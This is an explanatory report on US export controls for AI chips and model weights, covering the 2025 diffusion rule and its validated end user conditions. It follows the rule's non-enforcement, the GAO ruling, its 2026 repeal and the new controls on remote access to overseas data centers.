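Suppose that an Indian-owned data center company had wanted to buy 20,000 H100s in the summer of 2025, and that BIS had enforced the rule. A year earlier the company would not have needed an American licence. The order's TPP and its share of India's allocation would have been:

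20,000 × 15,830 = 316.6 million TPP

316.6 million ÷ 790 million = 40%

The small-order exception would have let the company buy about 1,700 chips a year, or 5,100 over the three years. At that rate, buying 20,000 chips would have taken almost 12 years.

The company's supplier could have applied for an ordinary licence. If no more than 60% of India's allocation was already taken, BIS would have presumed approval. But two orders of this size would have used 80% of the allocation, leaving too little for a third company with the same plans. The timing of the order would have mattered more than the company's security or the purpose of its data center.

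An agreement between the Indian and US governments could have doubled India's allocation. The order would then have taken only 20% of it, and four more companies could each have bought as many chips.

The company could instead have applied to become a national validated end user. The ceiling for such a user in the third quarter of 2025 was 1,266 million TPP, or about 80,000 H100s, so the order would have used a quarter of it. The purchase would not have counted against India's allocation, and the company could have bought more chips as the ceiling rose.

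The rule is inconsistent, however, about what the Indian government would have had to do before an Indian company could be approved. Under one provision, Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national company. Another makes a company from Tier 2 eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States. If the stricter provision governed, New Delhi would have had to negotiate an arrangement before any Indian company could reach the higher ceilings and build large data centers in India with American chips. The arrangement would then have been worth far more than a doubled allocation.

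The company could also have rented capacity from an American cloud company with universal approval instead of buying chips. This would have suited a business that wanted to run AI models for its customers, which the rule did not restrict. But the cloud company would have needed BIS's permission to let it train a model above the 10^26 threshold, and a company that had planned to operate its own data center would have had to give up that plan.

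If the project had moved to France, the data center would still have needed a licence, because the exception for Tier 1 did not cover a company with an Indian parent.

### The control on model weights

BIS also added model weights to its export control list if the developer had not published them and training had taken 10^26 or more operations. It used operations as a proxy for capability, arguing that models of a given design generally improve with more training computation, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold high because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

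The rule required a licence to export such weights to any destination. A company from the United States or Tier 1 could use an exception to store them at home or in a Tier 2 country, but only in a facility that met the rule's security standards. BIS would have presumed denial for a company from anywhere else, even if its facility was just as secure. BIS justified this by how easily weights can be copied. Stolen weights, unlike stolen chips, can be sent anywhere instantly, and after a single leak there is little hope of preventing further copies. The thief can also remove the safeguards that a developer builds into its public service.

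The control also covered foreign models. BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule that put weights trained abroad on controlled chips under American jurisdiction. A French developer that had trained a model above the threshold on H100s in Paris could have shared the weights with a German company that had a secure facility. It would have needed a licence from Washington to sell a copy to an Indian bank, and BIS would have presumed denial, even though no American company was a party to the sale and the model might have contained no American software.

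BIS also warned cloud providers about customers with foreign parent companies. If an Indian company's American subsidiary rented chips in Virginia to train such a model, the provider was supposed to tell the subsidiary about the licence requirement and ask whether it meant to export the weights. A provider that failed to ask could have been liable for helping with an illegal export.

#### Why open-weight models were exempt

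The French developer could have avoided these restrictions by publishing the weights for anyone to download. BIS exempted published weights partly because it does not usually control published technology. In addition, no open-weight model was known to have passed 10^26 training operations, and officials judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. BIS also thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Independent researchers and governments can examine published weights for dangers, and small companies can adapt them to uses that large developers neglect, such as translation.

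Under the exemption, a developer could release a model to the whole world, including China, but could not sell one copy to a secure bank in Mumbai without a licence that BIS expected to refuse. BIS's reasoning makes sense only while open models are clearly weaker than closed ones. The agency promised to keep monitoring open models' risks.

BIS tied the control to the progress of open models in another way. A closed model was exempt if its training had taken fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that people have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Companies could also adapt a published model and keep the result private without coming under the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The threshold for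 closed models would therefore have risen as open models improved, even if the improvements came from developers in China.

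## What did data centers abroad have to do to qualify for more chips?

A data center company abroad could exceed the limits on ordinary buyers if BIS approved it as a validated end user, a company that may receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. In return it had to guard its buildings, vet its staff, use no Chinese AI chips or networking equipment, account to BIS for its chips and admit American inspectors. These conditions were the part of the diffusion rule that most resembled domestic regulation. They dealt mainly with where computing power was, who controlled it and how well they protected it, and did not require anyone to test whether an AI model was safe.

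### The programme of autumn 2024

BIS had run a validated end user programme for companies in China and India since 2007. On 2 October 2024 it opened the programme to data centers in other countries where AI chips required a licence, then mainly in the Gulf, Central Asia and parts of South-East Asia. In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS expected only about ten applications.

An applicant had to describe its security, its network suppliers and how much computing power each intended use required. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it from doing so. Its government also had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then reviewed the application and set conditions based on the risk. Examples in the Federal Register notice include inspections by American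 officials and a ban on access for people working for "entities and/or countries of concern".

A company could not know its exact conditions before it applied, so the process was closer to negotiated licensing than to a general rule. The diffusion rule replaced much of the government's discretion with a published list of conditions.

The diffusion rule also dropped the requirement that approved data centers describe, twice a year, how they were using their computing power and what each customer did with it. That requirement was in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* as it stood in November 2024.

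### Universal and national approval

The rule divided the data center programme in two.

| | Universal approval | National approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies from the United States or Tier 1 | Companies from anywhere outside Tier 3 |
| Where it applied | Every country outside Tier 3 | One country for each approval |
| Limit on chips | Shares of the company's own computing power | A fixed ceiling, rising until 2027 |
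| Time for a decision | 30 days from a complete application | No deadline |
| Conditions | The published list | The published list, and others depending on the location |
| Customer list | Not required | With the application and twice a year |

Under the text of the rule, companies that qualified for universal approval could also seek national approval, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes it as the option for companies that did not qualify. Some Tier 1 companies would have had reason to prefer national approval. A French company that owned 50,000 H100s, for example, could have put only 3,500 of them in Kuwait under universal approval. With national approval for Kuwait, its limit there would have been about 100,000 by the end of 2025.

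If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. Neither could pass the chips to an unapproved company without separate permission.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised not to attach extra conditions to a universal approval when first granting it, but kept the power to add them later. A company with universal approval had to give 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data center, and 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. BIS could then require a licence for the transfer or set extra conditions for that country.

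### Where universal companies could put their chips

A company had to keep at least 75% of its chips in Tier 1 countries, which included the United States, and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. Other companies had no minimum share to keep at home, so a French company could have kept all its chips in Japan.

The shares applied to the total processing performance of all the advanced AI chips a corporate group owned. A group would have needed sites in at least four Tier 2 countries to use its whole 25% share, since three countries at 7% each make only 21%.

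The shares also tied growth in Tier 2 to growth elsewhere. A company at the 25% limit had to install three chips in the United States or Tier 1 for each one it added in Tier 2. To put 1,000 H100s in Kenya, a company needed about 14,300 in total:

1,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14,286

The 7% limit had little to do with the security of any particular building, because it applied even to a company whose data centers in Kenya met every standard.

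### The conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions for both approvals in 19 numbered paragraphs. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the ones on cybersecurity, building security and staff vetting.

#### Computers and buildings

An approved data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standards that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, as well as nine further controls. An assessor recognised by the FedRAMP programme had to certify this every year. A local auditor without that recognition could not do so, even if the host country's regulator trusted the firm.

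Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The company also had to be able to detect tampering with its hardware and have procedures to prevent "seizure of chips". BIS did not explain who might seize them, but the host government is one obvious possibility.

Stricter rules applied to the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to store these weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave those devices through every connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months, it could give access only through a narrow interface, such as one for asking the model questions.

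A model with a trillion weights of one byte each shows how strict this was. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit would have been:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

An ordinary gigabit office connection is about 2,000 times faster and could carry the whole file in a little over two hours.

#### Staff

The company had to vet everyone with access to the building or its systems. It was not supposed to give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, army or intelligence service in a Tier 3 country, or for a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei. Former employees of other Tier 3 companies, including Chinese companies not on any American list, needed additional checks, which would have included questions about continuing ties.

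The test was based on a person's past employers, not their nationality. It still applied well beyond China. Lebanon, for example, is under an American arms embargo, so a Gulf company would have had to reject a Lebanese technician who had once worked for a ministry in Beirut.

#### Chinese suppliers and owners

Approved companies had to show that they did not depend on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, or on any equipment that the US communications regulator lists as a security risk. They had to tell BIS about joint ventures and other cooperation with Tier 3 companies. They could not have any ties, including joint research, to what the regulations call military end users.

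They also had to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American companies. This condition covered their parent companies and subsidiaries, so a sovereign wealth fund that controlled a Gulf data center company would apparently have had to follow American limits on its own investments in China for the data center company to qualify for more chips.

BIS judged ownership by standards borrowed from the programme for American defence contractors. A company had to report any stake or loan from a Tier 3 investor. Holdings below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt, but only if the company's shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or a Tier 1 country. A company listed in Kuwait would have had to report even a single share held by a Chinese investor.

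#### Customers and uses

A company with either approval still needed BIS's permission to train a model above the threshold in a Tier 2 country, or to rent chips for such training to a customer from outside the United States and Tier 1. It could fine-tune an existing model of that size without permission if the extra training was no more than 25% of the original amount.

This mattered more to national companies than the limit on chips. By the end of 2025, a national company could have owned 100,000 H100s, enough to train such a model in about a month, but it would still have needed the US government's permission to use them to train one.

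A Gulf company also could not have run the most advanced closed models on its own. A data center needs a model's weights to run it, and an approved company could keep controlled weights in Tier 2 only at a site owned or operated by a company from the United States or Tier 1. The Gulf company could have bought access to such a model over the internet or let an American company operate its site.

Approved companies were responsible for keeping all items subject to the EAR out of activities including weapons programmes, work for the armed forces of Tier 3 countries, and censorship, unlawful surveillance and other human rights abuses. BIS did not define censorship or say how an operator should recognise it.

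The limits on Chinese customers were narrower than those on Chinese suppliers. Apart from the forbidden uses, no condition stopped a civilian Chinese company from renting chips to run models or to train one below the threshold. CSIS says that the approvals closed the loophole that let Chinese companies rent data centers abroad, but the rule's text supports this only for the largest training runs. BIS would have seen any Chinese companies on the customer list, and it could have added restrictions to a national approval.

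### A data center company in Kuwait

A Kuwaiti-owned company that wanted 60,000 H100s in the summer of 2025 would have needed national approval, because Kuwait's whole allocation for three years was about 50,000. National approval allowed about 80,000 at that point.

The company would first have had to send the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of the items it wanted, its customers, its security plans, its suppliers and its dealings with Tier 3 governments and armed forces. It would also have had to sign a statement agreeing to visits from American officials.

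A data center in Kuwait would have had to explain how it could prove that its chips stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel from the chips to a secure server nearby and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and Beijing is roughly 6,200 km from Kuwait City. If the chips had been moved to Beijing, the round trip to a server in Kuwait City would take at least 62 milliseconds, instead of the one or two it could take within the city.

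Officials from several departments would have reviewed the application. They might have asked the Kuwaiti government for assurances, or insisted on a formal arrangement with it, since the rule was inconsistent on that point. If the officials approved the application, BIS would have sent the company a letter and added its name to a public list in the regulations.

The company and its supplier would then have agreed on a security plan for the shipment that used vetted carriers and recorded everyone who handled the chips. The company would have checked the chips on arrival and told BIS within 30 days of any theft, loss or tampering.

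Once the data center was running, the company would have had to file four reports a year. Two, due in January and July, covered its stock of chips, when they had arrived and who its customers were. The other two, due in February and August, had to account for the whole corporate group's chips, including any lost, damaged or resold. The company would also have had to keep records for five years and tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a condition.

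BIS could ask at any time to see the records or visit the site. If inspectors had found 500 chips missing, BIS could have withdrawn the company's approval in Kuwait or everywhere, refused it further licences and sought penalties under American law. Withdrawal would have stopped new deliveries, but the list of penalties did not mention the chips already in place.

The company could also have lost its approval, and with it its supply of chips, through no fault of its own, even after spending heavily to meet American standards. BIS could revoke approvals that depended on an arrangement between Kuwait and the United States if either government ended that arrangement, for example over a diplomatic dispute.

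### What the conditions left unregulated

The conditions, set out in 19 paragraphs, did not require any testing of AI models. A developer did not have to check before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, although BIS had given those dangers as a main reason for the rule. The conditions also did not cover false or discriminatory answers, the use of personal data, or accidents caused by AI systems.

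The gap was partly deliberate. BIS allowed approved companies to offer access to models over the internet and to rent out chips for running them. It said it would forbid these services abroad only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. The exemption for published weights also applied, so a developer could have released a dangerous model to everyone without breaking any of these conditions.

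The conditions governed the supply of computing power, the training of the largest models abroad and the custody of their weights. They restricted everyday use of AI only through the list of forbidden activities. Because they governed conduct inside third countries, they count as regulation, and quite intrusive regulation of data centers, but they were not a general code for AI.

### Were the conditions worth their cost?

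BIS published no estimate of what the guards, audits and staff checks would cost. It estimated only the paperwork, which was a small part of what the conditions required a data center to do. It expected 800 extra submissions, which would take 1,200 hours in total at an hour and a half each, the highest figure BIS gave for any one type.

CSIS warned that national approval came at "a considerable cost", because a company would have to pay for compliance and disclose trade secrets to the US government, and might lose business in China. It thought the most important consideration might have been whether China would eventually lead in AI, since a company that had removed its Chinese suppliers might then need them.

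Many of the compliance costs would have been about the same for a small site as for a large one. With servers of eight H100s at $300,000 each, an illustrative compliance cost of $20 million a year would have added about 1% to the price of 60,000 chips and 13% to the price of 4,000. The largest American cloud companies would also have had less left to do, because they already met FedRAMP High in the data centers that serve federal agencies. Small companies could have avoided the expense by staying within the small-order exception or using the country allocation.

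Spending even hundreds of millions of dollars to protect a model from theft makes sense if the model is as dangerous as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) feared. BIS reasoned that a hostile government that had copied a model's design and code still could not use the model without its weights, and that one theft of weights could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model could do.

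That argument fits universal companies well, since they could store controlled weights in Tier 2 countries, but it fits national companies poorly. A Kuwaiti company that ran its own site could not hold controlled weights there, so the risk of their theft cannot explain why it needed windowless server rooms and assessors recognised by the United States. The case for those measures has to rest on the chips, which someone could steal, resell or misuse, and on smaller models that are still worth stealing. Both are real concerns, although a thief could not copy a stolen chip the way they could copy stolen weights.

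Checks on stock and location, which deal directly with smuggling, are therefore easier to justify for national companies than the full set of standards. BIS might have replied that a single standard was simpler to enforce, and that it could later allow trusted national companies to hold advanced weights. Neither view was tested in practice, because BIS stopped enforcing the rule eight months before the main security conditions were due.

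## Why was the diffusion rule abandoned, and when did it stop being law?

The Commerce Department said it dropped the diffusion rule because the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Critics had made the same points since January 2025. The rule's defenders thought keeping dangerous technology under control was worth some lost sales. Commerce stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, but it remained law for another 18 months, and one important part is still in force.

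### Lost sales

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as the Biden administration announced it. In a blog post quoted in Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025), Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, called it "sweeping overreach" and said it would undermine American leadership. Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips, so the limits on foreign purchases mostly restricted its own sales. Its protest is good evidence that it expected to lose money, but much weaker evidence that the United States would lose its lead.

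Eight days after the rule came out, the Washington think tank Brookings published a fuller argument against it. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that foreign sales fund American investment, which produces faster chips to sell abroad, and that limits on about 150 countries would weaken this feedback loop. Buyers left short of chips would look for suppliers beyond the reach of the foreign direct product rule, and some would turn to China. Brookings thought Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates were capable of investing in alternatives. It added that the same chips are used outside AI, for example to analyse large data sets, so a shortage would hold back other industries too.

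Brookings probably overstated the shortage, because it treated the 25% and 7% limits on the largest cloud companies as a cap on the market for American chips in these countries. The limits applied only to chips that the cloud companies owned. Other buyers could use the country allocation or the small-order exception, or seek national approval. At $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, India's basic allocation was worth about $1.9 billion over three years, while a single approved national company could have held chips worth about $12 billion in 2027. The loss of sales would therefore have depended mainly on how many companies BIS approved, and how quickly. Brookings had some reason for pessimism, since BIS had set itself no deadline for national approvals.

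Nvidia also did not necessarily lose a sale when it could not sell a chip in India. As long as TSMC's output limits how many chips Nvidia can deliver, a cap on one group of buyers mostly shifts chips to other buyers. This argument gets weaker as supply catches up with demand.

The argument about foreign competitors is stronger over ten years than over two. Brookings expected "newly ascendant" foreign chipmakers to take the business but named none. To escape US rules, any new supplier would have had to do without American equipment and software. Such a supply chain takes years to build, but relaxing the controls won't make it disappear once it exists. The rule never applied long enough to produce sales figures that could settle the question.

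*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security terms. Market share was not the drafters' main measure of success. If a large cluster in the wrong hands could help someone build a biological weapon, preventing that justifies some lost revenue. This defence works well for restricting buyers that refused the terms, but less well for the rule's limits on buyers that accepted them.

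Most of the companies on both sides had a stake in the outcome. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA CEO Huang Backs AI Diffusion Rule Repeal, Calls It 'A Failure'*, Anthropic endorsed the restrictions and wanted the government to extend them, arguing that AI should develop in line with American values and interests. Nvidia publicly rebuked Anthropic, saying that American firms should concentrate on innovation. Anthropic's support warrants as much skepticism as Nvidia's opposition, because Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the rule would have protected the weights of such models and limited the computing power available to some foreign rivals.

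By May 2025, the rule's critics were getting a better hearing in Washington than its supporters. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* recounts testimony to a Senate committee that month by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD. Altman wanted the government to think in terms of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though with some guardrails. Su asked for simple rules that would protect American technology while letting allies use it. Both ran companies with customers abroad, and neither offered a measurement of the rule's cost.

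### Complexity and offended partners

The rule's text supports the complaint about complexity. Finkle put its length at more than 200 pages. Its provisions conflicted on basic questions that a company could not have answered by hiring more lawyers: whether India needed an arrangement with Washington before BIS could approve an Indian company, and how to treat a Polish company's data center in Germany.

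Much of the rule's length, however, came from exceptions to its licence requirement. A worldwide requirement without exceptions would have been shorter and stricter. BIS had issued the rule in interim form and was taking comments until 15 May 2025, so it could have corrected the contradictions and kept the policy.

Brookings also predicted that the rule's complexity would favour the largest cloud companies. They would build close relationships with officials, shape the rules to protect their position and profit from high prices, while newcomers struggled to get approval. Brookings called the likely result a cartel. However, according to TechRepublic, Microsoft also called the rule misguided, though it was an obvious candidate for universal approval. Perhaps it expected to lose more from the limits on its growth abroad than it would gain from any shortage among its competitors. The prediction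 could still be right about smaller firms, for whom the security standards would have been a heavier expense.

The rule did offend partner countries, and both foreign governments and American companies objected to it. Fortune listed Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel among the friendly countries that faced limits. But BIS could have fixed this problem by adding countries to the top group or publishing criteria for joining it, so the complaint was a better argument for revising the list than for abandoning the rule.

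The replacement has also given offence. The diffusion rule put Singapore in the same category as most of the world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security now names it as one of five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This is arguably a more pointed judgement, although it affects far fewer governments.

The critics' case was about the rule's drawbacks and doesn't show whether it would have made anyone safer. A reader who thinks the next generation of models will be very dangerous could accept nearly all of that case and still want the rule. For someone who expects the danger to be modest, or expects weights and chips to leak anyway, even a small loss of sales would be enough reason to oppose it.

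### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, Commerce published the press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The release contained no estimate of lost sales or compliance costs.

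The diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because an agency cannot delete a regulation with a press release. In the release, BIS said only that it planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and would issue a replacement later. Even so, it was easy to think that the rule was already gone. BIS wrote on the web page that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, though it used "initiated" in a PDF version dated a day earlier. Nvidia had referred to the rule as revoked when it welcomed the new policy the week before.

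The administration still wanted to control AI chips abroad. On the same day, it announced guidance on three subjects: Chinese AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and protecting supply chains from diversion. Nextgov reported that, under the guidance on Chinese chips, using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The release on the BIS website refers more mildly to the "risks" of using them. Both versions address companies well beyond the United States and China.

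Leaving the rule on the books without enforcing it created uncertainty about older provisions that the rule had rewritten. In 2023, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The diffusion rule moved part of that requirement to another section of the regulations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Companies then asked whether the requirement still applied, and BIS did not confirm that it did until May 2026.

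The rule had also given suppliers new rights. As written, its small-order exception let a supplier send a Saudi company about 1,700 H100s a year without the licence that the 2023 controls had required for any such shipment. A supplier could conclude from the regulations that it was free to ship, or from the press release that it was not.

### The successor that BIS withdrew

BIS took nine months to draft a replacement. On 26 February 2026, it sent the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations before publication. The office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it. BIS had intended to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad, according to the government's official agenda for the project. The agenda is quoted in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan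 Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking.

The plan was therefore to revise at least part of the diffusion rule. According to the blog, it was unclear why BIS had withdrawn the draft, but a new version was likely soon because AI was high on the administration's agenda. BIS did not publish anything for another eight months.

BIS could probably have repealed the rule much sooner, since it did not have to follow the usual rulemaking procedure. A short rule repealing it in May 2025 would have avoided most of the confusion. However, repealing the whole rule would also have removed provisions that the administration later chose to keep.

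### Was the non-enforcement policy itself a rule?

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the Congressional Review Act of 1996 had required Commerce to send its announcement to Congress. Under that law, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it.

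On 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treated the press release as two separate actions. The first was the planned rescission. GAO agreed with Commerce that this was only the start of a process, so Congress had nothing yet to review and the diffusion rule remained in effect.

The second action was the order not to enforce the diffusion rule. GAO applied the ordinary legal definition of a rule, which is an agency's statement, with future effect, that implements law or policy. The order met this definition because it came from an agency, applied to every company the diffusion rule covered, had future effect and changed policy. GAO concluded that the order was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

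Commerce had two main objections. It argued first that the order was not final, citing a test that federal courts use to decide whether someone can sue an agency. GAO replied that this test applies to private lawsuits, not to oversight by Congress. It added that the order was final in any case, because Commerce had not issued it as a draft, asked for comments or described any later step that might change it.

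Commerce's second objection was that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion. Agencies routinely decide which violations to pursue without Congress reviewing each decision. The Congressional Review Act also exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. Commerce cited earlier GAO decisions in its favour, including one on a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO had held that the policy only redirected prosecutors and did not change the underlying law.

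GAO thought the chip case was closer to one from January 2026, in which the credit union regulator had used a press statement to stop requiring some credit unions to report their overdraft fee income. In both cases, an agency had lifted a duty for everyone subject to it. GAO also cited Commerce's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the order had little effect on outsiders.

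This reasoning is persuasive but not conclusive. GAO held that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, so companies' obligations were formally unchanged, as immigrants' obligations had been in the Justice Department case. The difference is one of degree, because Commerce had suspended an entire set of rules for everyone, with no end date and no exceptions. GAO had reached the opposite result for a 12-month grace period on student loans, partly because borrowers still owed their payments and interest continued to build up.

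### What the decision changed

The decision had little practical force. GAO works for Congress and cannot order an executive agency to do anything. According to Pillsbury, BIS had not submitted the press release and gave no sign of whether it would. Submitting it would probably have made no difference, because overturning the non-enforcement policy would have required both houses to pass a resolution, and then either President Trump to sign it or two thirds of each house to override his veto.

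The decision did make it harder for companies to assume the rule no longer applied. Suppose that in June 2026 a supplier shipped 5,000 H100s to an Indian company without a licence. The order was well above the small-order limit, so the text of the regulations required a licence. At the price used above, the chips were worth $187.5 million, and the maximum civil fine was twice that, $375 million.

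The Trump administration had said it would not pursue such a case. But Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring one, in this example until June 2031, and a new president takes office in January 2029. Banks, carriers and repair firms that knowingly dealt with the chips also faced some legal risk. A supplier would have had a good defence because it had relied on a public statement by the agency that enforces the rule. Pillsbury still advised companies to keep checking transactions against the diffusion rule and decide how much risk to accept.

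### What BIS deleted and what it kept

Most of the diffusion rule stopped being law on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it through the same interim final rule that introduced new controls on remote access to chips. The BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

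BIS wrote that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced", which is accurate because Kessler gave his order before the first compliance date.

The table draws on a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and on a list of deleted sections that Gayed, an investment newsletter writer, compiled in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

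| Part of the diffusion rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for AI chips going to any country | Deleted; the earlier requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 are back, and five more countries now need licences |
| Country allocations | Deleted |
| Exceptions for Tier 1 companies and for small orders | Deleted |
| Ceilings for approved data centers | Deleted |
| Control on model weights | Deleted, along with the provision that covered weights trained abroad |
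| Exception for companies that make products containing AI chips | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Kept |

Since the repeal, an Indian company has not needed a US licence to buy 20,000 H100s, unless it plans to rent computing power to Chinese customers on a large scale. A French developer can also sell its model weights to an Indian bank without US approval.

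The control on weights had been the first of its kind, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Its removal leaves no general licence requirement for the most advanced closed models. The government may still be able to restrict particular models by writing to their developers, as Commerce did with Anthropic in June 2026, five months before the repeal.

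BIS kept the worldwide scope that the Biden administration had given the foreign direct product rule, which matters more for the future than anything it deleted. If BIS had restored the narrower scope of 2024, its new licence requirement for Malaysia would not have covered many chips shipped there directly from Taiwan.

### How easily one administration undid the rule

BIS ended the rule in practice with one press release, 118 days after publication. It did not need approval from a court or legislature. Because the rule was not part of a treaty, BIS did not need foreign governments to agree either, and the 18 countries in the top group had no legal right to keep their privileges. The agency's new leaders abandoned the rule under the same broad discretion that had allowed BIS to write rules for most of the world without other countries' consent.

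The rule's timing made it easier to abandon. The Biden administration issued it in its last week and left enforcement to its successor. By May 2025 companies had not yet had to install guard posts or replace Chinese networking equipment to comply, so few had a financial interest in keeping the rule. The controls on China, which had been in force for more than two years when Trump took office, have lasted much longer, although his administration has loosened some of them. A worldwide rule adopted early in a presidential term might also have been harder to drop.

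The formal repeal came 555 days after the announcement, and agreeing on a substitute took even longer. Throughout those 555 days, a company in a third country could not be sure which American rules applied to it, or which would apply when it finished a data center that takes years to build. The repeal gives it little more certainty, because BIS can make a new licence requirement take effect on the day it is published.

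## What does the November 2026 rule demand of data centers abroad?

The rule that repealed most of the diffusion rule also introduced two licence requirements. The first concerns data centers in any foreign country that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The second covers most sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. The first is the bigger change in the law, because BIS had long held that its controls did not cover renting out chips over a network.

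### Why renting was outside the controls

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that move from one place or owner to another. A customer who rents computing power sends data to a distant machine and gets results back, but the machine does not move. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed that view in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds that BIS also did not consider it an export to let a foreigner run software on an American server, provided that the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

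The opinions became much more important in October 2022, when Chinese companies lost free access to the best AI chips. A company in Hangzhou that could not buy H100s could still rent a thousand of them in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on shipments. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that data centers in South-East Asia could legally supply Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent with computing power until November 2026. It cites Singapore's Megaspeed, which bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, as the kind of company the new rule targets.

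BIS had already begun to regulate some remote use, for example through the diffusion rule's limits on renting out chips for the largest training runs. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, as published in the Federal Register, requires the companies that receive the chips to screen out unauthorised remote users.

It was unclear whether BIS could go further without a new law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, partly because many saw a gap in the agency's powers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. It still needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

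The November rule regulates hardware, so it does not rely on that power. BIS requires a licence to supply chips to a data center that will rent computing power to certain customers. If the chips are already there, changing their use is an in-country transfer, which can also require a licence. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position but not abandoned it.

The new control covers only overseas data centers, and a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. If an operator in Osaka turns away a Chinese-owned customer, that customer could therefore look for capacity in the United States without coming under the rule.

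### The control on data centers

The new section 744.24 applies when a supplier has "knowledge", in the broad sense described above, that advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control a "logical extension" of the licence requirement for selling chips to the same companies, and will review applications case by case. Since January it has reviewed some sales to China in the same way, including sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (BIS 2026). Chinese companies now face a similar review for chips of that class whether they buy them at home or rent them on a large scale abroad.

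The control depends more on who owns the customer than on where its staff work. It covers a games studio in Tokyo with a parent company in Shenzhen, but not a French company whose engineers log in while visiting Shanghai. It also applies to large customers from the other arms-embargoed countries, such as Lebanon.

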